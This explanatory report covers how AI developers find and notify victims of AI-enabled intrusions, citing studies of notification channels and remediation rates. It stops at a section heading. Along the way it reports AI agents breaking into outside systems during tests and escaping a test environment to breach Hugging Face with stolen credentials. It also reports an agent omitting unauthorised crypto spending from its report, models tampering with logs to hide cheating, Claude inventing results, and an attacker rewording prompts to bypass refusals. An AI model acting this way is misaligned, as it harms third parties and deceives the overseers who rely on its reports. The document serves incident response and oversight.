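# How AI developers and researchers notify the victims of AI-enabled compromises

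## What victim notification is and how AI companies learn of victims

Victim notification means telling an organisation or person that someone has attacked, entered or misused their systems, accounts or data. Police forces and security companies do it routinely. AI companies now do it too, because criminals and spies use AI models to break into computer systems, and because the companies' own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves with software tools) have sometimes broken into systems. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that Claude had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic had contacted two of them by the end of that month, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

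A provider is a company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, that runs an AI model and can see how its customers and its own agents use it. To help a victim it discovers, a provider has to work out whose system the intruder entered, find someone there who will read its message, persuade that person that the message is not a fraud, and stay within the law throughout.

### Four kinds of notice

Security people use "notification" and "disclosure" loosely, and four different messages go by those names.

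| Notice | Who tells whom | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Victim notification | An outsider tells the organisation or person harmed | An attack, entry or misuse that has already happened |
| Vulnerability notification | An outsider tells the operator of a system | A known weakness in that system, whether or not anyone has exploited it |
| Vulnerability disclosure | The finder of a new flaw tells the vendor that makes the product | A flaw that the vendor probably does not know about |
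| Customer breach notice | A hacked organisation tells its own customers | The theft or exposure of the customers' data |

Chen and van der Ham-de Vos (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?*, distinguish disclosure from vulnerability notification by whether the recipient and the public could already know of the flaw. In a disclosure they could not, so the finder and the vendor talk over a trusted channel and keep the flaw quiet while the vendor prepares a fix, often against the 90-day deadline that Google's Project Zero made customary. Vulnerability notification usually comes later, when someone scans the internet and finds machines that still lack the fix. Secrecy matters less by then, since criminals may have read about the flaw too, but there are far more recipients. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos count a disclosure as large once it involves five vendors, whereas a vulnerability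 notification can go to thousands of operators.

Victim notification concerns an intrusion rather than a software flaw, which makes it harder for the recipient to check and act on. An operator who hears about a published weakness can look it up and test the machine for it, but one who hears that an intruder was in the network last month has only the sender's word and whatever logs the organisation kept. Installing a fix does not undo the damage either, because the intruder may still have stolen passwords.

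The customer breach notice, which the hacked organisation sends, is the kind most people have received. Its timing often depends on victim notification, since a company cannot warn its customers about a breach it has not discovered.

A single incident can call for all four. Deutscher (2026), in *Researchers link another hacking campaign to OpenAI agents*, reported that in May 2026 OpenAI agents misused RubyGems, a service that hosts code libraries for the Ruby programming language. The agents also tried at least six times to exploit a previously unknown flaw that could expose users' API keys, which work much like passwords. Telling RubyGems what the agents had done is victim notification, and telling its team about the flaw is vulnerability disclosure. If other services had run the same code and not fixed it after the flaw became public, warning them would have been vulnerability notification.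 If keys had leaked, a message from RubyGems to the affected users would have been a customer breach notice. The RubyGems team found no sign that anyone had stolen keys this way, although the researchers who uncovered the activity said they could not rule it out.

### How a case comes to light

Most public cases of AI-enabled intrusion began when a customer misused a model or a provider's own agent entered a system without permission. Outside researchers can also discover either kind of intrusion by coming across its traces.

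AI providers normally learn of customer misuse through their own monitoring. Automated classifiers flag suspicious use of an account, and investigators then read what the account did. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-linked group used Claude to target roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful. Detection is difficult because the attackers posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests, and real security testers make very similar requests. The number of victims per account has also grown. In a threat report (a provider's public account of misuse it detected and stopped), Anthropic (2026) described a hacktivist, several financially motivated individuals and a state spy who each kept up campaigns against multiple victims. The company wrote that such campaigns would have needed many skilled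 operators a year earlier.

When a provider's own agent is the intruder, the provider has to search its own records because there is no suspicious customer to notice. In one of the July incidents, Claude broke into a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target in its exercise. Anthropic had run these tests without the misuse monitoring that it applies to its public models. It began a review only after OpenAI announced on July 21 that OpenAI models had left a test environment and entered Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The review started on July 23, covered 141,006 test runs, and had identified all three incidents by July 24.

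The search was fast but incomplete. It relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in those transcripts, about seven months after it occurred in January 2026. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and reported that it had notified all affected parties. The number of victims a provider knows of depends heavily on which records it searches.

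Outside researchers get their evidence from the machines attackers use. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex leave a log of the user's prompts on the computer that runs them, and Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, has collected many of these logs. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) recounts how the owner of a hijacked server copied the intruder's files and gave them to the research group OALABS. The files contained more than 1,000 agent sessions, in which OALABS found breaches of at least 14 companies. Researchers can also trace a provider's own agents. The group that connected the RubyGems activity to OpenAI included Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit.

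The OALABS case also shows how a provider can hold evidence of a crime without recognising it. Across those roughly 1,000 sessions, Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex flagged one, and the attacker got around most of them by rewording the request. He had also copied his Claude installation from a software developer, so tracing the activity to an account might have led Anthropic to a second victim instead of the attacker.

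### Why victims depend on outsiders

Companies commonly learn from outsiders that they have been breached. The latest widely used figures come from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a yearly summary of the breaches that Google's incident-response firm investigates. In 2025, 52% of the organisations it covered found the first evidence of the breach themselves, 34% heard from an outside body, such as the police, a CERT or a security company, and 14% heard from the attacker, typically in a ransom note.

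Ransomware attackers have a reason to announce themselves because they lock up a victim's data and demand payment. In these cases, 44% of victims heard first from the attacker and only 15% from an outside body. Spies and data thieves have no reason to reveal themselves, and their activity resembles ordinary work because they use stolen credentials and the victim's own administrative tools. They also prefer equipment that security software does not monitor. Espionage intrusions in the 2025 sample went undetected for a median of 122 days.

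The full edition, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), has data going back to 2011, when 94% of victims learned of their compromise from an outside source, including attackers. The share fell to 63% in 2012 and has since moved between 38% and 69% with no steady trend. It fell from 57% in 2024 to 48% in 2025, but it had already been as low as 38% in 2017, so the latest improvement may not last.

In 2025, intruders had been in victims' systems for a median of 25 days when an outside body notified the victim, compared with 9 days when victims found the intruder themselves. In 2024, the medians were 11 and 10 days. Mandiant attributes the longer stays of 2025 largely to espionage and to North Korean workers who had obtained jobs under false identities. Outsiders probably hear about more of the quiet, long-running intrusions because victims miss them, so the gap does not necessarily mean that notification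 was slow.

These figures cover only breaches that Mandiant investigated. They largely miss small organisations that never hire an incident-response firm, and they exclude breaches that nobody has discovered, so dependence on outsiders is probably greater than they show. The figures also provide little information about AI, because Mandiant did not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches resulted directly from it. No comparable count exists for AI-enabled intrusions. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached are a very small sample, but the earliest of the July incidents dated back to April, a far longer delay than is typical in Mandiant's figures.

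### What sets an AI provider apart

Most parties that notify victims have some relationship with them. An internet service provider can write to its own subscribers or place an infected customer in a "walled garden", a restricted connection that shows little except the warning until the customer acts. In one trial that Chen and van der Ham-de Vos review, 87% of customers placed in the walled garden fixed the problem, compared with 75% of those who got only an email from the same company. Warnings from strangers have mostly been far less effective.

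In a misuse case, an AI provider usually has a contract with the attacker, or with someone whose account the attacker stole, but not with the target. The target may never have used the provider's products and may not know why an AI company is writing to it.

Yet the provider may know more about the intrusion than the victim does. Its records can contain the attacker's instructions, the commands the agent ran and the data they returned. The logs OALABS recovered even included a report by Claude on each target it had compromised, explaining how it had gained access and what the stolen data might be worth. Police rarely find such an orderly account when they seize a criminal's server.

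The record covers only activity on the provider's own service, so it omits anything the attacker did by hand or with another company's model. Anthropic acknowledged this limit for the espionage campaign. The record can also be wrong. In the same campaign, Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as discoveries. A provider that trusted its transcripts without checking them could therefore send a breach notice to an organisation that had not been breached.

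When an AI provider's own agent is the intruder, the company that caused the harm also holds the primary evidence of it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler raised this problem about Anthropic's incidents, adding that Anthropic reviewed the evidence only because of an unrelated event. Victims can search their own logs, but they depend on the provider for the agent's records, and the provider has a legal and commercial interest in how the incident is described.

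### Contacts and measures

A provider that has no existing relationship with a victim has to find a contact address. Domain names and blocks of network addresses have public registration records, which can be looked up through the WHOIS system, and the person or office listed there is called the WHOIS contact. Network and hosting companies also publish an abuse contact, an address for reporting harmful activity on their networks. Neither contact necessarily leads to the victim's security staff. The provider can instead go through a computer emergency response team (CERT, sometimes called a CSIRT), often a national body, which takes in security reports and passes them to those affected.

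Researchers have spent a decade testing how well messages through these channels work, mostly with vulnerability notifications, using a few standard measures. The reach rate is the share of intended recipients who received or saw the notice. Some studies calculate it by subtracting the emails that bounced, while others give each message its own web link and count the recipients who opened the link. Researchers once also embedded a logo in the email and recorded when it loaded, but spam filters and newer mail programs have made that unreliable. The response rate is the share of intended recipients who replied. The remediation rate is the share of notified systems that their operators fixed or cleaned within a stated time.

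A remediation rate alone doesn't show how well a notice worked, because some operators would have fixed the problem anyway. Careful studies therefore include a control group of comparable affected systems whose operators receive no notice. Suppose researchers warn the operators of 1,000 vulnerable systems and leave another 1,000 unwarned, and a month later 300 of the first group and 200 of the second are fixed. The remediation rate is 30%, but the notice accounts for only 10 percentage points of it. The comparison works only if operators are assigned to the groups at random. If researchers warned every operator with a working address and used the rest as the control group, the difference would partly reflect how well run the warned operators were.

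The best-known high remediation rate, 57%, should be read with caution. It comes from researchers who notified the operators of 212,805 machines vulnerable to Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos point out that the emails went out three weeks after heavy publicity about the flaw, and that the researchers had first excluded 56% of the vulnerable machines they detected, mainly devices that their administrators probably couldn't repair. At the low end of their review, a 2024 campaign about misconfigured servers for internet-connected devices had a remediation rate of 2.25%.

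Both measures are harder to apply once a break-in has happened. A researcher can often scan a system from outside and see whether its operator has fixed a known weakness, but a scan cannot show whether an organisation has removed an intruder and changed its stolen passwords. A control group would also mean knowingly leaving some victims unwarned while an attacker might still be inside their systems.

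## Working out who was harmed and who should be told

An investigator who opens a flagged session usually has a very long log but no victim's name. A session is one continuous run of a model on a task, and its log mixes four kinds of material that are not equally trustworthy: the instructions the model received, the model's reasoning and remarks, the commands it sent, and the responses from other computers.

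Replies from other computers are usually the best evidence, since the provider doesn't control the machines that produced them. If the agent asked a server for a list of its users and received a plausible one, it had probably gained access to a system. If it received an error, the attempt probably failed, whatever the agent wrote afterwards. The agent's instructions are weaker evidence, because an attacker can lie about who owns a target. Even instructions given in good faith can lead the agent to the wrong target, as happened when Claude's fictional target shared a web address with a real company.

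The investigator then has to find out whose system it was. The log normally contains a domain name or a network address, but the address often belongs to a cloud company that rents machines to thousands of customers, so it doesn't show which customer was using the machine. OpenAI described such a case in its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion. One of its agents broke into a test application that a customer ran on Modal, a company that rents out computing power, and launched part of the attack on Hugging Face from there. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not breached. An investigator who relied only on the network address would have identified Modal as the victim instead of its customer. Hugging Face faced the reverse problem when tracing the attacker, because traffic relayed through the customer's machine would seem to come from that customer.

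The log of a single session may also show only part of a compromise. OpenAI's agents had improvised a shared message board, and on July 10 one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board for the others. A later agent's log would show it using one user's credentials but not where they came from, so an investigator would need both agents' logs to connect the theft to the break-in.

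It is even harder to establish whether an intrusion was permitted, because the log of a hired security test can look just like the log of a crime and doesn't include the contract that would distinguish them.

### Why a transcript can mislead

The best-known example of a misleading transcript comes from the espionage campaign of November 2025, in which Claude's output included false reports of success. The attackers had to check everything, and so does an investigator working from the same transcript. If the transcript includes a claim that the model has taken over a server, the investigator has to find a reply from the server that confirms it. If the log has no such reply, the provider can ask the organisation to look for a login at a particular minute before anyone calls it a breach.

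Models also leave things out of their reports. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an OpenAI research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without authorisation and omitted the spending from its report. A provider that searched its agents' final reports for signs of trouble, which takes far less work than reading every action, would have missed the spending.

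OpenAI found that models in its tests sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to keep the grading system from detecting that they had cheated. The models wrote openly about these plans in their reasoning, so investigators have good reason to read the reasoning alongside the actions.

Missing logs can hide a real victim, as can omissions and tampering. In its questions about the Hugging Face case, Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the agents' activity logs. The only remaining evidence of the activity in those logs is whatever the victims' own systems recorded.

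### Two companies, one intrusion

Unusually, the victim of the Hugging Face intrusion knew about it before the developer whose agents were responsible. Agents in an OpenAI security test reached the internet on July 8, 2026, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then published an account of it on July 16. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

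On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research network, but nothing yet linked it to Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI's staff examined an account that the agents had been using to store files on another company's storage service (OpenAI calls the company "Organization 1"). The files included Hugging Face credentials, so on July 20 OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face again, this time to have them cancelled.

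Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. It added that its evidence also included the network name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Details like these are indicators of compromise, technical traces that let others check whether they were attacked. With three matches, both companies could see that they were probably investigating the same event. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a software developer's short chronology, dates OpenAI's realisation to this exchange. OpenAI told the public the next day.

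By then Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to the FBI. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, OpenAI made the attribution roughly ten days after the agents escaped. The notice came too late to help Hugging Face catch the intruder during the intrusion, but it identified the intruder and gave Hugging Face access to a company that held the rest of the evidence.

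OpenAI's first statement, on July 21, credited its own security team with discovering the anomalous activity. That is fair for OpenAI's own network, but the later technical report shows that nobody at OpenAI had connected the activity with an outside victim until the credentials turned up. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. On May 26, for instance, agents doing unrelated research work used six Hugging Face users' exposed credentials to create a repository on the site. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access at around the same time. On June 27, a tool raised an alarm about the security test itself, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary.

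On July 5 responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software store. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw on July 6 and resumed the tests on July 7. So the company had a working routine for disclosing vulnerabilities, and used it two weeks before it knew it had a victim to notify. Reporting a flaw is easier than notifying a victim because the software's maker is already known.

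### OpenAI's search for other victims

After OpenAI learned that its agents had entered Hugging Face, it had to find out how many other companies were affected. OpenAI (2026) gave a partial answer in a July 28 update to its first statement. The agents in the Hugging Face case had used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, and agents in other tests had entered a few more. OpenAI said it would keep notifying the owners of those services directly, and that it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face compromise.

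The search then grew, partly because OpenAI broadened what it was looking for. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the page where it posts its findings, OpenAI explains that it first treated the intrusion as a security problem. It later came to see a wider problem of models resorting to improper strategies to solve hard tasks. A search for improper strategies also has to count harm done without a break-in, such as when an agent fills someone's website with notes to other agents.

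Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, published in October, gives the fullest account of the search. OpenAI is working backwards month by month from the July intrusion through its training and testing records. The archive holds about 50 petabytes, which the company estimates would take one person around 66 million years to read. OpenAI first runs a broad search for suspicious activity, then narrows the results with three passes of AI review. Human investigators examine the remaining cases individually. The work uses about 7,000 of Nvidia's high-end chips and costs over half a million dollars a day. Few other organisations that discover victims could afford this, and most would have to search only a sample of their records.

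OpenAI has also published its rule for when to notify an organisation, which few companies do. It sends a notice when a model bypassed the organisation's security controls without authorisation, or affected the availability of its systems or services. When in doubt, it leans towards notifying, even if it is unclear whether the operator meant the data to be public.

It sorts the cases into five categories. The table gives each category's ordinary meaning and lists people other than the site's operator who may have been harmed. The last column is an inference from the kind of activity and is not part of OpenAI's rule.

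| Category | What the agent did | Who else may be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Access control bypass | Got past a login or other restriction | People whose records lay behind it |
| Use of exposed credentials | Logged in with a password or key that someone had left in public | The owner of the password or key |
| Query or command injection | Sent input that made the site run the agent's own instructions | People whose records the site holds |
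| Access to runtime internals | Reached the memory, settings or files of the running program | Other services whose passwords sat in those settings |
| Agent spam | Posted material on someone else's site | Readers and volunteers who clean it up |

The rule fits agent spam poorly. An agent that edits an open wiki hasn't bypassed anything, because anyone may edit it, and thirty stray edits won't take the site offline. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's page as it stood on September 25, gives a broader version of the rule, under which OpenAI would also start with cases where its models' misbehaviour had "negatively impacted" outside websites. That wording covers the wiki, but it is vague enough that two investigators could read the same log and disagree about whether a case qualifies.

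A rule about organisations can also miss individuals. The same summary reports 53 instances in which agents uploaded pictures supplied by users to image-hosting sites under unlisted links. OpenAI worked with the hosts to remove most of the pictures. The uploads left the hosts' security intact and their services running, so neither of OpenAI's two main tests identifies a victim, but the people whose pictures were uploaded have an interest in knowing.

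By September 26 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, including four Australian government bodies. A later section covers the Australian notices, one of which concerned Medicare statistics. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) gave the same figure on October 2. It is not a count of breaches, because OpenAI said that a notice "does not mean that any private information was accessed", or that a model had compromised anyone's system. The figure will also go out of date, since the search was only a month old and the company expected to find more cases, some of them months in the past. According to OpenAI, the list includes governments, universities and public agencies because agents doing research tend to seek out authoritative sources.

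OpenAI wrote the rule, decides who falls under it and runs the search. Outside scrutiny has been narrow. The security firm CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's findings on the Hugging Face case, but it did so as an adviser to OpenAI's lawyers. The research groups METR and Redwood Research also examined the models' behaviour, but Fortune (2026) reported on September 7 that OpenAI had limited their review to roughly the week of the breach. An organisation that an agent entered in March, for example, therefore depends on OpenAI's own search to find it.

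### False alarms and missed victims

Layers of review help because, when real cases are rare, most of the alarms a single reviewer raises can be false. Suppose a broad search picks out 10,000 sessions, and in 200 of them (2%) the model harmed an outside organisation. An AI reviewer reads all 10,000 and flags 90% of the real cases, which is 180, and misses the other 20. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 harmless sessions, which is 490. Of its 670 flags, only 180 (27%) are real cases.

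If the provider sent a notice for every alarm, it would send nearly three mistaken notices for each correct one, even though the reviewer seems quite accurate. There are so many harmless sessions that even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than correct ones.

If a second reviewer that is just as accurate, and makes its mistakes independently, checks the 670 alarms, about 162 real cases and 25 false alarms remain, so 87% are real. A third pass leaves about 146 real cases and one false alarm, but by then 54 of the 200 victims have been missed, compared with 20 after the first pass. Each extra pass spares some strangers a false alarm but leaves more victims uninformed. In practice, a second pass would probably remove fewer false alarms than this, because similar models tend to misread the same sessions.

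Whether it is worse to send a mistaken notice or to miss a victim depends on what the notice asks for. Suppose the log contains a password that may still work. Changing it takes minutes, and leaving it unchanged could let the next intruder in, so it seems right to send the notice even if there is only a one-in-four chance that the password works. Now suppose the notice tells a small company that someone has probably been through its whole network. If that is wrong, the company may pay an incident-response firm to look for an intruder who was never there, and may ignore the next warning. Before sending that kind of notice, a provider should have a person read the log and confirm that it contains the server's replies.

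OpenAI's stated lean towards notifying is easiest to defend when the doubt is about the website, such as whether its operator meant a page to be public. The operator can quickly answer that question, which the provider can't answer itself. Notifying is harder to defend when the doubt is about whether the agent got in, since the recipient may have no logs from the time. In either case, the provider can say how sure it is and why.

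### Stolen keys and hacked suppliers

The owner of a stolen API key is also a victim, and an easy one to overlook. The agents found credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed in public, then acted under those users' names. They could reach anything the users' accounts could, and the site's records would show those accounts doing it. If a stolen key belongs to a paid service, the owner gets the bill. If an AI provider bans the account behind an attack, it may be banning the owner, as could have happened to the software developer whose copied Claude installation turned up in the OALABS case.

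A provider also has a practical reason to tell the key's owner. A key works until someone cancels it, so warning only the organisation under attack leaves the intruder's way in open. And if one agent found the key on a public page, other people may have found it earlier. The message to the owner is therefore both a victim notification and a vulnerability notification.

Reaching a key's owner usually requires an intermediary, because a key often reveals which service issued it, but only the issuer can look up whose it is. That is why OpenAI took the credentials it found to Hugging Face, and why it referred to notifying service owners in its July 28 update. Whether the account holder is then told depends on the service. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access keys as a precaution. It also promised to contact partners and customers directly if its investigation found that the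 intrusion involved their data, as Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* recounts.

These customers are downstream victims, people or organisations harmed through the breach of a supplier that held their data or access. There can be many of them. In August 2025 intruders stole access tokens, which work like API keys, from Drift, a sales chat tool owned by Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to their records at Salesforce, which stores sales and support data for other businesses, and the tokens gave access to those records. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid, claimed the theft, but Google did not at first confirm the connection.

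The harm spread further because the stolen records included support requests, into which people paste passwords and keys. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the 700, searched its own stolen records and found 104 of its customers' API tokens. It replaced them and notified the customers. In November 2025 Salesforce cut off another connected supplier, Gainsight, after a similar theft that Google linked to more than 200 customers' records. ShinyHunters claimed to have got into Gainsight with secrets from the Drift theft, but criminals' accounts of their own success, like AI models', may be unreliable.

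Suppose an AI provider had found the Drift theft in its logs. Writing only to Salesloft would have been slow, because each company that receives the message has to read it, believe it, and work out whom to tell next. Writing to all 700 customers might have been impossible, because the log of a theft in progress may not contain the customer list. A workable rule is to tell the supplier at once, since it can cancel the tokens and knows its customers, and to write directly to any customer whose name or data appears in the log. The provider should also tell Salesforce, which could shut off the connection for everybody, as it did with Salesloft's cooperation on August 20. The customers should generally tell the people named in their records, since only they know who those people are.

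Telling the supplier a day before writing directly to the companies would address most of a provider's possible objections, which are that the letters would interfere with the supplier's own response and that hundreds of companies would call the supplier while it is still trying to understand what happened. Waiting a month would leave stolen keys working during that time.

### Finding victims from outside

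Outsiders without a provider's logs usually start from a website where something odd has happened. They know who the victim is and have to work out who was responsible, whereas a provider knows who the intruder was and has to find the victim.

Public traces sometimes make it possible to work out who was harmed. Fortune (2026) reported on September 9 that independent researchers had followed what they took to be OpenAI's agents across a dozen more websites. On a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, agents made close to 30 edits between May and July, leaving links to help one another with tasks. On simple text-sharing sites, researchers found more than 100 messages in which agents worked together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. Vanderbilt University's public website statistics showed agents requesting one campus news page tens of thousands of times. The requests contained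 the agents' queries to an FBI crime database, so those queries appeared in the public log, along with one user's access key.

That log shows at least two parties worth telling. The university's web page was abused, and the unnamed key owner's credential was visible to anyone who looked. A researcher who publishes before the issuer has cancelled the key gives it to every reader. The FBI, whose database was queried, is a third candidate, though the log doesn't show whether the queries did any harm.

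Attribution is the least certain part of this work. The Nightingale researchers, who had studied a German wiki that agents turned into a message board, noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from connections with known OpenAI addresses. They inferred that OpenAI staff had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. If so, the company knew of an affected site and did not disclose it. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on timing, and visitor records don't show what the visitors understood or whether anyone at OpenAI wrote to the wiki's moderators. Similar caution applies to the scans alleged in Hale (2026), *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*. A count of requests can show that something visited often, but not that it got past a control or harmed the service, which are OpenAI's criteria for sending a notice.

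Sites that publish their visitor records are also rare. Wikis and university statistics pages appear in these reports because anyone can read them, but an agent that entered a company's private server would leave nothing for an outsider to find. The victim may learn more from its own records. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own logs with the help of an openly available AI model, and Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that the intruder took 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The reconstruction also revealed other victims, whose systems the agents had passed through first. Few organisations, and hardly any small ones, could do this.

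The remaining way to check a provider's list of victims is to let outsiders read the provider's logs. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems. They will evaluate how well OpenAI's models are aligned and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. The announcement did not assign them to look for affected organisations that OpenAI's own search has missed.

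## Finding a contact who will read the notice

A provider that has identified whose system its model or agent entered still needs an address that reaches a person, and the usual addresses often fail. When researchers emailed reports about almost 36,000 vulnerable websites in 2016, recipients opened fewer than 6% of them. A notice about a break-in must pass through the same mailboxes and spam filters, and researchers testing vulnerability notifications have recorded in some detail where messages got lost.

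### The available channels

Registration records, also called WHOIS data, are the traditional place to look for a contact. A domain name's record covers whoever registered the name. A network address has a separate record, which covers the operator of a block of addresses, usually an internet provider or hosting company, and normally includes its abuse contact. Looking up one record takes a minute, but looking up thousands is harder because WHOIS services limit the number of queries and the records have no common layout for a program to rely on.

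An internet standard from 1997 recommends that organisations keep mailboxes under set names, including security@ and abuse@, so a sender who knows the domain names can write to any number of organisations without looking up addresses. The message usually bounces if the organisation never created the mailbox, and the sender may hear nothing if nobody reads it any more.

A security.txt file is a short text file, kept at a fixed place on a website, that lists where to report security problems. It became a published specification in 2022, and a program can read it as easily as a person can. It only helps if the organisation has created one, and Chen and van der Ham-de Vos report that most recipients in a 2024 campaign offered neither the file nor anything equivalent in their replies. The file also belongs to a website, so there is nothing similar to look up if a log contains only a network address.

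A person has to fill in web forms, make phone calls and prepare letters. Every form is different, and many use CAPTCHAs to block programs. Phone calls are quick once someone has found the right number. Letters can work better than email. In a 2021 campaign that Chen and van der Ham-de Vos review, 76.3% of the website owners who got a letter fixed a privacy setting, compared with 33.9% of those who got an email. But the researchers had to find the addresses by hand, and some were still wrong. Letters also take days to arrive, which matters much more when an intruder may still be in the victim's systems.

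Sometimes the sender can reach a victim only through the hosting company, because only the host knows which customer was renting a machine, as Modal did in the Hugging Face case. The sender writes to the host's abuse contact and asks it to forward the message. One email can cover many customers, but this works only if the host is willing to forward it.

CERTs also take long lists sorted by country, and a later section explains how they work. Not every country has one. In one of the experiments below, between 8% and 19% of vulnerable machines, depending on the weakness, were in places without a CERT.

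### Where the messages were lost

*Hey, You Have a Problem* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2016) tested four of these channels on 44,790 websites. Of these, 43,865 ran WordPress, a popular program for building websites, and had flaws that already had a fix. The other 925 were among the 10,000 most visited sites and had flaws specific to each site, which their owners probably didn't know about.

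The researchers split the sites at random into five equal groups. For the first group, they wrote to four standard addresses at each site (security@, abuse@, webmaster@ and info@). For the second, they used the email address in the domain's WHOIS record, and for the third, the abuse contact of the network hosting the site. They sent lists of the fourth group's sites to CERTs in the 20 countries with the most affected sites and to two international bodies, FIRST (a worldwide association of response teams) and Ops-T (a closed community of vetted security professionals). The fifth group was the control. Every report had its own code, which let the researchers see when somebody opened it. They sent the first messages on 14 January 2016 and reminders two and four weeks later, then counted the fixed sites on 16 February.

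| Channel | WordPress sites: receipt confirmed | WordPress sites: report opened | WordPress sites: fixed | Popular sites: report opened | Popular sites: fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard addresses | 4.1% | 3.1% | 25.1% | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| Domain WHOIS contact | 8.1% | 6.3% | 26.5% | 16.2% | 11.4% |
| Hosting network | 45.5% | 5.4% | 25.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% |
| CERTs and similar bodies | 86.3% | 6.9% | 25.9% | 37.8% | 16.8% |
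| Control group | – | – | 23.3% | – | 2.2% |

For hosting networks and CERTs, "receipt confirmed" means only that the intermediary got the message. The site's owner may never have heard of it.

The WHOIS group contained 8,773 WordPress sites. The researchers had no usable contact for 1,731 of them, mostly because the record had no email address, and messages about another 771 bounced. They got no informative response for 5,557 sites, nearly two thirds of the group. Contacts for the remaining 714 sites confirmed receipt in some way, and somebody opened the report for 550 of those.

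The most common result was no reply. The message may have gone into a spam folder or an abandoned mailbox, or someone may have read it and decided not to reply. Spam filters certainly stopped some messages. The researchers set up their own mail server and tested their messages on Gmail's and Outlook's filters first, but mail systems still rejected the messages for 562 sites as spam, and a few recipients wrote that they had seen only the reminders.

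Standard addresses worked much better at large organisations. Every message bounced at half of the WordPress sites but at only 28% of the popular ones, and someone confirmed receipt at 22% of the popular sites and 4% of the WordPress ones. Popular sites probably have enough staff to maintain such mailboxes. But fewer than 20% of the popular sites whose WHOIS contact opened the report were then fixed, a much lower share than for the other channels. Stock and colleagues suspect that the registered owner of a big site's domain often isn't in close contact with its engineers.

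About 40% of those who opened a report acted on it within a week. But so few opened one that the campaign hardly changed the WordPress sites as a whole. Owners fixed 25.8% of the notified sites and 23.3% of the control group, where many of the fixes came from routine updates. The difference was larger among the popular sites, which had no ready-made update to install. Owners fixed 12.6% of the notified sites there, against 2.2% of the control group. Some of that difference was luck. Nine sites used the same faulty component from an outside supplier, who repaired it during the study, and all nine were in the notified group. Without them, the notified figure would still be above 11%.

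Cetin, Gañán and colleagues (2017), in *Make Notifications Great Again*, ran into even more dead contact addresses. They sent notices about nameservers (the machines that hold a domain's address records) whose settings let strangers alter those records. They found 21,506 active domains that depended on such servers, at 4,149 network addresses, and ran three successive campaigns, each with its own control group.

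In the first campaign of one study, researchers emailed nameserver operators at the address that each domain's technical record should include. About 69% of the 1,326 messages bounced, as did 84% of the retries to abuse@. In the second campaign, they emailed the domains' owners, mostly through WHOIS. About 40% of the messages bounced, as did 89% of the retries to abuse@. Only the third campaign, sent to the abuse contacts of the networks hosting the servers, mostly got through, with 36 failures out of 417. Over the whole study, more than half of about 5,000 emails bounced, and guessing a standard address such as abuse@ was by far the worst method.

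The first campaign had the best remediation rates. After 19 days, 14% to 18% of the operators who received a message had fixed their servers, depending on the version of the message, against 5% of the control group. That comparison overstates the notices' effect, because Cetin and colleagues excluded operators with dead addresses from the notified groups but couldn't exclude them from the control group, to which they had sent nothing. Of the 1,326 operators they tried to notify, about 527 received a message, and about 86 of those fixed the problem. If the other 799 did so at the control group's rate of 5%, that would add about 40, for a total of roughly 126 of the 1,326, or 9.5%. On that assumption, the campaign raised the remediation rate by four or five percentage points, rather than the eleven that the published rates suggest. A better message could not have helped the majority of operators,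 who never received one.

### Going through an intermediary

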